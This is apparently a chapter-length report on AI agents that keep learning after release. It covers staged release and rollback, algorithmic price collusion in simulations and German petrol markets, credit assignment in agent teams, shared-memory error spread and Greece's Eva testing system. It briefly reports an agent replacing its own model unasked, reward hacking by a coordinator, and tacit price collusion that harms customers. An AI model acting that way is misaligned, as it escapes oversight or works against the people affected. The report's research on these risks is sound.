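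The problem is greater in a multi-agent system. A routing agent in shadow mode might recommend the southern depot every day and appear to perform very well because the depot is empty. No lorries act on its recommendations, so the queue they would cause never forms. The five-opponent version of EvoPathBench includes this kind of feedback, but the opponents' strategies are fixed, so it does not show how other learning agents would respond.

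The next step is a staged release, which lets the new version act for a small share of users or with limited permissions. Lonkar recommends it after a prepared test, but prefers shadow running or human approval for agents that can change records or start outside processes. The team should set the conditions for stopping in advance, as it would in a regulator-approved change plan, and give someone clear authority to stop the release. The version on trial must not update itself, because the team would then be monitoring a different version from the one it tested. Instructing an agent to stay fixed is not enough. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that an agent had replaced its own model without being asked, so organisations have to enforce a freeze through access rights and separate approval.

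A staged release limits how many people a bad update can reach, but a small trial may not reveal rare harm. If an update harms one family in 1,000, a trial with 200 families has an 82% chance of showing no harm. The agency would need about 3,000 families for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Reaching that number would take 150 days with every family on the new version, so the update would no longer be limited to a small trial.

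### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback, which restores an earlier version after an update has gone wrong, works best on the agent itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a system can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the world, which the system can reverse only in part. If the answering agent has sent 60 families to the wrong building, restoring last week's version will give the next family the right address, but the 60 families will still have the wrong one.

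Even within the system, deleting the original mistake may not be enough, because the wrong address may have gone into a summary, a skill and the sorting agent's memory. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* adds that rollback has to restore search indexes and other dependent parts along with the visible memory. Chen and colleagues point out that a team can repair only the copies and derived records it finds, so it should say which it has checked and which it could not reach. To do this, the team needs the system to record where each piece of information went. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

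For actions in the world, the usual substitute is compensation, a further action that offsets the earlier one. A system can cancel a booking or refund a payment, and the agency can send the 60 families a correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which actions have such a remedy and requiring explicit permission for those that do not. If a correction arrives before a family sets out, the error does little harm. It helps much less if the family has already paid for the journey and missed its appointment, and no compensating action helps if the agent has given a woman's address to the husband she fled.

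Compensation also becomes harder when several agents have acted on the same mistake. After the wrong address goes out, the sorting agent may give the missed appointments to other families, and the routing agent may send fewer supplies to an office that seems quiet. Restoring the original appointments would take them from families who had done nothing wrong, and the office might not have enough supplies for everyone who came.

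## Pricing programs that learn against each other

Competing sellers' pricing programs, unlike the agents in EvoPathBench, can face rivals that are also learning. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that by 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon products had automated their prices. Pricing is the best-documented case of separately owned learners interacting in real use, partly because prices are often public.

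The worry is that such programs will learn to keep prices high. Managers who agreed to do this would be running a cartel. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms arrive at high prices without an agreement, by adjusting to each other.

### How Q-learning sets a price

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a much simpler method than those in the earlier sections. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. Each cell holds a value $Q$, which estimates the total profit from charging that price now and choosing well afterwards, with later profits counting for less. After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

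$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big[\pi_t + \delta \max_{a} Q_t(s_{t+1},a)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the price charged, $\pi_t$ is the profit that followed, and $s_{t+1}$ is the next situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far new information moves the estimate, and $\delta$ sets how much weight the program gives future profit.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.80 in the last period, and the program's table gives a value of 5.00 to charging 1.80 again. It does so and earns 0.33, and the best value in the next situation is 5.20. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the new value is

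$$0.85 \times 5.00 + 0.15 \times (0.33 + 0.95 \times 5.20) \approx 5.04$$

Charging 1.80 now looks slightly better than before. Nothing else in the table has changed, which is why Q-learning is slow.

A single Q-learning program will eventually find the best policy if it keeps trying every price in every situation while gradually phasing out its random choices. But the proof also requires that each price in a given situation always has the same chance of producing each result. A learning rival breaks this condition, which makes the problem non-stationary. If the rival in the example had cut its price to 1.55, charging 1.80 would have earned about 0.19 instead of 0.33. The table would then mix results from two versions of the rival, one of which may no longer exist. Nobody has a general proof that two such programs will settle into stable behavior, so Calvano and colleagues ran them to find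 out.

### A simulated market with two sellers

In the main experiment, two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make, and customers can also buy neither. If each firm chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. If they acted as a single monopoly, they would charge about 1.92. The programs choose from 15 prices, ranging from a little below 1.47 to a little above 1.92.

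Each program observes its own profit and the prices that both firms charged in the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 cells in the table. The programs have no information about demand, cannot send each other messages and are not instructed to cooperate. At first they choose prices at random, but they do so less and less often over time.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They treated a session as finished once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, after about 400,000 periods with little exploration and several million with a lot. With exploration in the middle of the range, sessions took 850,000 periods on average.

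To measure the result, they placed the average profit $\bar\pi$ on a scale from competition ($\pi^N$) to monopoly ($\pi^M$):

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Across all the settings, $\Delta$ was between 70% and 90%. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 85%, which means each firm earned about 44% more than under competition. $\Delta$ fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

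### Why neither program undercuts the other

High prices might just mean that the programs had learned badly. Economists speak of collusion only when a firm keeps its price high because undercutting would cost it more later. In this market, each firm earns 0.337 per period at the monopoly price and 0.223 at the competitive price. A firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn 0.412, but only until the rival reacts. If the rival then charges the competitive price for ever, undercutting does not pay as long as

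$$\frac{0.337}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 0.412 + \frac{0.223\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{0.412-0.337}{0.412-0.223} \approx 0.4$$

The programs had a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.95. When the researchers lowered it to 0.35, the profit gain $\Delta$ dropped to 16%. The gain was also small when the programs could not see earlier prices and so could not react to a price cut. The programs therefore priced roughly competitively when punishment was impossible or could not deter them.

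In the most direct test, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to charge whichever price would earn the most immediately, for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period. Both then raised their prices in steps, and the punishment was usually over within five to seven periods. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, the second program dropped to about 1.54, however large the first cut had been. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

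After a small forced price cut, both programs went below the cut price. This makes sense as a punishment, but would not be expected from a system that was merely drifting back to its resting point.

### Would this happen outside a simulation?

At five minutes per period, 850,000 periods would take about eight years. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but note that profits began to rise long before the programs settled. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation first. To test how much of that training would carry over, the researchers gave settled programs new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination was specific to the pair. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to the original level.

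Whether the programs collude also depends on the settings. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reviews work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude at all. It also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. Some critics doubt that the programs' reactions to price cuts are punishments, since in one study the programs reacted the same way to price rises.

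Whether pricing programs collude also depends on when they update their prices. In most simulations both programs change their prices at the same moment. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let each firm update at random times and varied the chance that the other would update simultaneously. Programs that took no account of the rival's price, or saw only its average since their last update, colluded only when updates often coincided. Programs that could see the rival's current price colluded even when updates rarely coincided. The paper concludes that the danger may be exaggerated in markets where firms update independently and cannot easily see each other's prices. Petrol stations do not meet the second condition, because they can easily see each other's prices.

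### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. According to its makers, the software learns from past sales and prices, and most stations let it work without human intervention.

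No public record shows which stations bought the pricing software. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in a summary of the accepted paper how the team inferred which ones did. For each station, the team looked for abrupt changes in four measures: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

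Stations that adopted the software might have differed from others in ways that also affected their profits, such as having a new manager. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. If a brand's head office was promoting the software, its stations were more likely to get it for reasons unrelated to their own management. By this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%.

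In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted pricing programs than where none had, but they did not rise where only some had. In a draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in markets with exactly two stations did not change when one station adopted, but rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, when both did. That adds €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. An earlier draft gave a lower figure of 28%, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) repeats.

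Stations in fully automated markets became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. That resembles the punishment in the simulation. The 2021 draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs, as expected if the programs needed time to learn.

The study's main weakness is that it inferred adoption from prices, so some stations it counted as adopters may only have changed their pricing policy. But such random errors would not easily produce a rise that appears only where every station has adopted. Better demand forecasts are not a good explanation either, because they should also have helped stations with no local competitor, where the effect was much weaker.

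The possibility that neighbouring stations were running the same program is harder to rule out. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one developer, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If two neighbours both used it, the higher margins may have come from a shared design or pooled data rather than from two separate learners adjusting to each other. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they could not see which software a station used, and recommend that competition authorities carry out a census.

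### Language models as sellers

Language models weaken the objection about training time, because a firm can instruct one in ordinary language and start using it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested GPT-4o agents as sellers over 300 rounds, whereas Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of periods. It cites a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues as evidence that language models can collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that long training could also let competitors exploit the older programs. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a published blueprint that firms can already use to build shopping and merchant agents that run on Claude.

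Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found that checking a language model's written reasoning would not be enough for an auditor to detect collusion. They tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers. The model whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept its prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market.

These experiments may overstate the risk in practice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies pair identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, while real competitors use different models, instructions and information. Calvano and colleagues raised the same doubt about experiments with Q-learning. Unlike the petrol study, the experiments with language models also do not measure what real customers paid.

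### What the law covers

Competition law deals most easily with programs that carry out an agreement between people. In 2016, the UK's competition authority acted against two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon who had agreed not to undercut each other. They had programmed their software to undercut everyone else. When it malfunctioned, they complained to each other by email, and those emails gave investigators their evidence (Mondaq, *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance*).

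Authorities are also pursuing competitors that share one pricing tool. The best-known American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A November 2025 settlement with the US Department of Justice bars RealPage from using real-time, granular pricing data, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026). The department has since warned that it may criminally prosecute competitors that use the same tool and understand that it will use their private data to set one another's prices. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and that a federal court let a group of states continue their own case against RealPage and three landlords.

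None of this clearly covers two separate programs that learn on their own to keep prices high, because the law has usually required some form of agreement or concerted practice. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* describes how the UK authority has named this risk "agentic collusion" and is screening markets for coordination by algorithms. But screening can find high prices without showing that anyone broke the law.

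Governments can instead regulate prices directly, whether people or software set them. Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise their prices only once a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) compared margins shortly before and after the rule took effect and found that petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents a litre, while diesel margins did not change significantly. The effect on petrol was strongest at the start and then weakened. The rule makes price rises simultaneous, which made collusion easier in simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues. They also cite several studies that link higher prices to a Western Australian rule that has required stations to change their prices together once a day since 2001. The early German figures cannot show whether learning software contributed to the increase in German petrol margins.

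### When every program works as designed

Each program in the simulated market raised profit, as its owner wanted, but customers paid the higher prices, and neither program's reward took them into account. A test of one program alone could not have revealed this, because the high prices depended on how the two programs reacted to each other. Even a test with a different trained partner would at first have shown a profit gain of only about 20%. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities run pricing programs through simulated scenarios and flag any that respond to price cuts in order to keep prices high. Such a test would include a rival and would have to follow prices for some time, since sellers also match each other's price cuts in ordinary competition.

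Aid agencies could run into the same problem without setting any prices. Suppose two agencies each receive 20 families a week, four of whom have no identity papers and take months to register. Each agency's sorting agent learns from the share of accepted families who are registered within a week, which starts at 16 out of 20, or 80%. Both agents learn to raise this share by referring families without papers to the other agency. Soon each agency registers 16 out of 16 accepted families on time, a score of 100%, while eight families a week go back and forth between them. Testing either agent separately would show an improvement. To find the problem, the agencies would have to count the families missing from both agencies' figures.

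The comparison does not extend to motive. High prices hurt customers and benefit the firms, so a firm has little reason to correct a program that has learned to keep prices high. The agencies gain nothing from sending families in circles, unless a funder pays them by their scores, and their staff would want to stop it as soon as they noticed. The agencies can also openly agree on who takes which families and share the data to check, whereas competing firms would break the law by agreeing on prices.

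Updating at different times helped the agencies' routing agents coordinate their convoys, but when petrol stations change prices at different times, it can be harder for their programs to coordinate, which benefits customers. Coordination is difficult even when developers train agents for a shared goal, because the agents have to adapt to one another's changes.

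## Teams of language-model agents that learn together

A single owner can reward a whole team of agents for a shared result, whereas competing sellers each keep their own profit. The team can learn by having developers train its models together, by reading and writing a common memory, or by having software change which agent does which task. A shared goal removes the conflict of interest between the agents, but they still have to adapt to one another, and it is often unclear which of them were responsible for the result.

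### Training models to use each other's answers

Language models often gain little from discussing a question, because their training did not teach them how. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, trained several models to do it together. Each agent first answers a question alone. In later turns it sees everyone's earlier answers and writes a new one, and the majority answer after the last turn becomes the team's. A separate model, the verifier, estimates the chance that each answer is correct. The reward for an agent's answer combines its own score with the scores of the answers that come after it:

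$$R_{t,a} = \frac{V_{t,a} + \sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\bar{V}_{t'}}{\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}}$$

Here $V_{t,a}$ is the verifier's score for agent $a$'s answer in turn $t$, $\bar{V}_{t'}$ is the team's average score in a later turn, and $\gamma$ sets how much later turns count. In a two-turn discussion with $\gamma = 1$, a half-finished first answer that scores 0.3 but helps the team reach an average of 0.8 in the second turn gets a reward of 0.55. A safer first answer that scores 0.5 but leaves the team at 0.4 gets 0.45. Training then updates each agent's weights from these rewards.

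The main experiments used Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The researchers trained agents on one kind of question and tested teams of three on another to see whether the skill carried over. The two kinds were school mathematics problems and questions about whether a statement follows from a short text.

| Trained on → tested on | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text → mathematics | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
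| | Trained | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics → text | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| | Trained | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The untrained teams ended up worse than they started, while the trained ones kept improving. Trained models that answered alone did about as well as the original model, so they had learned to use a discussion rather than to do better mathematics. When the researchers tried the shortcut of training a model to copy 1,280 of the best discussions, its team's accuracy in mathematics fell to 52.5% by the third turn, about 11 points below the untrained team.

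Training only one member of the team may not work either, and Park and colleagues use a simple game to explain why. An agent can give a finished answer, which pays $R_{\text{ind}}$ now, or share a rough idea, which pays a smaller amount, $R_{\text{col}}$. If its partner shares too, both later earn a larger reward, $R_{\text{syn}}$. When the partner shares with probability $\pi$, sharing is worthwhile only if

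$$(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \;\ge\; R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$$

With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, collaboration is worthwhile only if the partner shares at least half the time. An agent that trains with a less cooperative partner learns to work alone, which earns it more reward. In simulations of longer games, an agent with a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating even when the partner collaborated 50–70% of the time. Two agents that learned together collaborated much more.

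These were small models answering questions with known answers, and they did not learn during the tests.

### Correcting the wrong agent

MAPoRL rewards an agent for everything that follows its answer, including improvements that another agent made without its help. This is an example of the credit assignment problem, the problem of deciding which agent caused a shared result.

Suppose the aid agency adds a translator to its team. A mother writes that her son cannot breathe at night, and the translator translates this as "cannot sleep at night". The sorter marks the case as routine, which is reasonable for a child who sleeps badly, and the answerer offers an appointment in two weeks. A few days later the boy is in hospital. Staff see in the record that an urgent case was marked as routine and correct the sorter, which learns to treat sleeplessness in children as urgent.

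The correction would have helped this boy, so it passes a test on his case. But it also fills the urgent queue with children who sleep badly, and the translator still makes the same mistake with the next adult who cannot breathe.

Automatic training with a shared reward would make a different mistake, because it would blame everyone. Say the translator gets such messages right 70% of the time, and a correct translation always leads to a good outcome. After a wrong one, the sorter is cautious enough to save the case 10% of the time. Before anyone acts, the chance of success is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. The result was 0, so a method that gives every agent the same credit gives all three −0.73. A fairer method measures how the chance of success changed as each agent acted:

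| Agent | Chance before it acted | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 0.73 | 0.10 | −0.63 |
| Sorter | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Answerer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credits still add up to −0.73, but most of the blame now falls on the translator. A developer can estimate these chances in a simulation by rerunning the case many times from each point, but the agency sees the boy's case only once, with one outcome.

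Equal credit can still work given enough cases, because the sorter's good decisions also appear in successful runs and the undeserved penalties average out. The number of cases needed depends partly on how many decisions share each result. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) surveys 84 works and warns that the signal for any one decision can become harder to estimate as runs get longer. Most academic experiments use runs of 10 to 100 steps, while one commercial system reports up to 4,000, so published results may overstate how well these methods work at that scale. Only one work in the survey explicitly estimates the credit for a single message by comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise.

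Failures also tend to show up far from their source. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first symptom. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In 90% of the runs from Magentic-One, one of the systems studied, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents did not use it. An agency that corrects whichever agent produced the visible failure will therefore often miss the cause.

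### Learning who does what

A team can also improve by changing how it divides the work. Zhang's survey separates this into decisions about when to start another agent, which agent to give a job to, how agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the stopping decision by reinforcement learning.

Its clearest public example of a trained coordinator is Kimi Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The coordinator splits a job among other agents, up to 100 of them in the Kimi K2.5 version and 300 in K2.6. In training, its reward is

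$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures how well the task went, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards finishing faster than one agent would, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the agents for completing their jobs. The two bonuses encourage exploration, since a coordinator that always does everything itself never finds out whether splitting the work would help. But a bonus for parallel work invites reward hacking. The coordinator could start agents that do nothing useful, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ is there to discourage this.

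Moonshot also reduces both $\lambda$ values to zero during training. Suppose splitting a job lowers its quality from 0.90 to 0.85 but earns a bonus of 0.10. Splitting then scores 0.95, higher than keeping the job whole, but once the bonus is gone the coordinator learns not to split it. Moonshot has not published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the training, so the public record is better evidence of the system's scale than of how much the learned coordination improved its work.

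Other methods learn by comparing whole-team runs. *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026) tries each query eight times, compares the rewards, and gives the same credit to every agent and routing decision in a run. It adds a separate reward for each agent's own answer, because an agent could otherwise pass on noise and leave the others to make up for it. *DecArena* (2026) also compares eight complete runs per task, over 20 rounds of training. Its efficiency reward depends on success, so agents have no incentive to save effort by giving up. Neither precaution addresses side effects that the reward doesn't measure, such as the drop in refusals after Shao and colleagues' program searched for a better coding workflow.

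OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but as of May 2026 neither company had disclosed whether it trains the agents to coordinate. Neither Park and colleagues nor Zhang documents a team of agents that kept learning together while serving real users.

### Training together and then staying fixed

Developers can train the agents together before release and then freeze each agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. During training, the software can use information that no single agent will have later, such as the correct answer and every message the agents exchange. It can also rerun a case with one decision changed. After release, each agent acts only on the information it receives.

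This removes one source of non-stationarity. The translator behaves the same way next month as it did when the sorter trained with it, so neither agent has to adapt to changes in the other. The system also doesn't have to assign credit automatically after a live failure. Staff can investigate the boy's case for a week before they change anything.

Credit assignment is still a problem during training, however, and registration rules will change even if the agents don't. Freezing the team also makes it harder to replace one member. If the old translator often understated symptoms, the sorter may have learned to compensate by treating mild complaints as urgent. A more accurate translator would then make the team worse until the sorter was retrained. Similarly, Calvano and colleagues found that their pricing programs lost most of their coordination when they were paired with new partners.

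Zhang points out that a model learns to work with the particular prompts and tools in its surrounding software, but most academic methods train it in a purpose-built environment and deploy it in another. The agency would need to train and test the whole team with the software it will use, then release it as one unit.

### How one person's rule reaches everyone

Agents with frozen weights can still learn together through a shared memory. In an early example from the 2026 post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, several Claude Code agents working on one task can share a file of notes.

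In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how mistakes spread through shared memory in ordinary use. They studied single agents that served many users, so their figures do not describe teams, but several agents reading one shared memory would face the same problem. One of the agents, EHRAgent, writes code to answer questions about hospital records. It saves each question with the background knowledge and code it used, then retrieves similar entries as examples for later questions.

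In one case, a user asks how many patients there were "last year", and the agent correctly counts the calendar year. Another user explains that by "last year" they mean the past 12 months, which is also a valid meaning. The agent stores that exchange, so when a third user asks the original question, it counts the past 12 months and gives a wrong answer without mentioning the change.

The researchers wrote 34 conventions of this kind, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. They paired each one with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, completed correctly without it. They also tested a remedy in which a language model rewrote each entry before storage to remove conventions that belonged to one user. The table gives the share of later runs that the convention changed:

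| Shared memory | Original entries | Rewritten entries |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital records | 60% | 41% |
| eICU hospital records | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

These rates show that an agent readily applies one person's rule to someone else. They do not measure how often this happens in ordinary offices, because Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would clash with the later tasks. The errors were also hard to notice. With the original eICU entries, the agent gave a confident wrong answer in 98% of the failures and no answer in the other 2%.

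Rewriting worked well in Slack because the memory was only conversation. In the hospital systems, it removed the explanation but left the code that applied the rule. A rounding convention might be in one line that a program could find, but a convention about the whole procedure affects how the code joins tables and combines results, so there is no single line to remove. For conventions of that kind, rewriting reduced the rate in MIMIC-III only from 44% to 41%.

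Deleting a bad lesson may not end its influence either. Suppose the agency's agents follow a shared note and send all medical cases to the northern office for a month, until staff delete the note. The month's records still show every medical case going north, so an agent that looks for patterns in them may write the same note again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found links between faulty old lessons and faulty new ones, but could not establish that the old ones caused the new ones.

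The proposed remedy uses a single agent that keeps records of past tasks. For each new task, the agent retrieves past records, decides whether to write guidance from them, and discards any guidance afterwards. Discarding the guidance instead of storing it raised success on simulated household chores from 26.7% to 54.7% with the model Llama-4-Scout, and from 92.7% to 96.0% with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next. It also worked better on a shopping test with both models.

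This does not necessarily contradict the OEL experiments, where training on written lessons worked far better than training on raw records. Wang and colleagues' agent also writes lessons but, unlike OEL, does not keep them. OEL also learned from one small puzzle game at a time, so its lessons had fewer chances to be used where they did not apply.

### Private and shared memory

With private memories, each agent has to discover for itself that the registration office has moved. A shared memory lets all of them use the new address after one family reports it, but it also spreads a wrong address just as quickly.

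Sharing notes also weakens the agents' ability to check one another. Suppose three agents vote on the address, each using its own notes, and each is wrong 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three read one shared note with a 10% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes the answer look reliable.

Conversation can have a similar effect even when agents have no shared store. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) exposed models to groups that recalled facts wrongly. GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.63% to 41.59% in the short term, but the group had little influence on what the model remembered in the long term.

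Shared memory can also cause harm when every stored fact is true. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a hypothetical laboratory where a student tells a shared agent about a medical appointment on Friday afternoon. Another student later asks who is free on Friday, and the agent may use the private information in its answer. For the aid agency, office addresses and opening hours belong in shared memory, but details of a family's health and whereabouts belong in a store that agents can open only for that family's case.

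### Readable notes and changed weights

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning after release is much riskier when people cannot read the updates and nothing limits how far they can move the agent from the version its developers tested. If many agents also share memories that people cannot read, a change in one agent's goals or values could spread to the others unnoticed. When memories are stored as text, people can look for such changes and remove the memories if the agent drifts too far.

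The post also treats readable memory as a benefit for oversight. A monitor that sees only an agent's actions and current reasoning has to guess what the agent learned last month, but if memories are stored as text, it can read them. A filter can also check what the agent retained instead of everything it was shown. Checking memory can reveal problems that ordinary replies don't show. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that an error could disappear from a model's normal answers but remain in its memory, where a well-aimed question could bring it out again.

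The post allows that weight updates, and not just notes, could be necessary for the hardest work, such as mathematics or cancer research, and *angles of attack for continual learning safety* expects some memories to be more efficient as text and others as weights. But catastrophic forgetting can affect a model's safety as well as its skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that a model learning aggressively from use might gradually overwrite the patterns that made it safe.

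Weight changes are also harder to undo than text edits. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed agents with ones that change themselves. Resetting a fixed agent returns it to a known state, and staff can check against its weights and tools because they stay constant. In a self-evolving agent, a problem can survive from one update to the next, and even the checking software may change. The survey says that developers can reverse a text edit exactly but cannot precisely roll back a change to the weights. Restoring a saved copy, as with the adapters in CLaaS, is less exact than reversing a text edit.

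Storing what agents learn as text also has weaknesses. According to the series, an agent can copy itself more easily if everything it has learned is in ordinary files, because it doesn't need to take the model's weights. Unreadable shared memory is still the greater concern, according to the post. A more immediate problem for an aid agency is that staff may not have time to read hundreds of notes a day. They may also read a note without seeing its effect, as with the hospital code that looked clean after rewriting.

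Even so, readable notes would help with the agency's misdirected correction. If the sorter's new rule were stored as a sentence in memory, someone puzzled by the crowded urgent queue could search for "sleep", find the rule, and trace it to the boy's case and the original message. Staff couldn't search for a rule stored in the weights, so they would have to suspect it and then test for it.

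## Public programmes that learned while serving people

Systems much simpler than a language model have already learned while making decisions about travellers, refugees and patients. In 2020, a system called Eva chose which travellers Greece would test for COVID-19. A year earlier, an algorithm decided what support jobseekers in Jordan, many of them Syrian refugees, would receive. From 2023 to 2024, another algorithm sent toothbrushing prompts to dental patients in Los Angeles. Eva is the best evidence that online learning can work when the stakes are high, while the Jordanian experiment shows how such a system can miss the outcome that matters most.

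### How Eva chose whom to test

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only about one in six arriving households. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) describes how Eva, a reinforcement learning system, allocated the tests across all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. *Nature* published the study in September 2021 (Scimex, *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning*, 2021).

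Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arriving, giving its country and region, and the age and gender of the person who completed it. Eva used these details to sort travellers into types, starting with one type per country. Once a week, it used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps only the few factors that clearly improve a prediction, to find groups with more infections than the rest of their country. If a region was one of these groups, it became its own type. Age and gender never made a difference, probably because one person's details stood for the whole household.

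Only about 2 in 1,000 tested travellers were infected, which makes the raw share of positive tests unreliable. If 50 people from a small country take the test and one is positive, the raw rate is 2%, or ten times the average, on the evidence of one person. The raw rates were so noisy that assuming no infections anywhere would have produced smaller errors. Eva instead combined each type's results with those of other countries under the same travel restrictions:

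$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{\alpha + P}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

$n$ is the number of tests on that type in the latest 14 days of results, and $P$ is the number of positives. The values $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the similar countries and act like extra positive and negative tests. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 299.4, which corresponds to a rate of 0.2%. The small country's estimate is then 1.6/350, or about 0.46%. A country with 100 positives in 5,000 tests has the same raw rate of 2%, but its estimate is 1.9% because it has enough data of its own.

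Eva gave each type a risk score, called an optimistic Gittins index, that rises with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about it. It included uncertainty because testing only the types with the highest estimates would have left Eva with no recent data on the others. The designers also adjusted the system so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests in 14 days. On average, 500 tests produce 2.5 positives if the infection rate is 0.5%, and only 0.5 if it is 0.1%.

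For most of the season, Eva gave about 40% of its tests to travellers whom a system without exploration would have skipped, to keep its information up to date. By its own estimates, this meant finding fewer infections in the short term, because the average infection rate among the people it tested was about 20% lower than it would have been without exploration.

Eva also had to plan each day's tests, about 5,300 of them, before getting any of their results, which took up to 48 hours. Without new results, the scores would have stayed the same all day and the type with the highest score would have used up the tests. So after assigning a test, Eva added the expected result to its calculations. For the small country above, it would add 0.0046 of a positive test and 0.9954 of a negative one. This leaves the estimated rate unchanged but reduces the uncertainty, so that type's score falls and another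 can overtake it. Eva made the same adjustment for tests that were still at the laboratory.

### How many more infections Eva found

Greece had originally planned to test arrivals at random. Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so the researchers estimated what it would have found, using a method called inverse propensity weighting. Suppose 1,000 people arrived from one country, and Eva tested 400 of them and found 4 infections. If random testing would have covered only 170 of them, it would have found about

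$$4 \times \frac{170/1000}{400/1000} = 1.7$$

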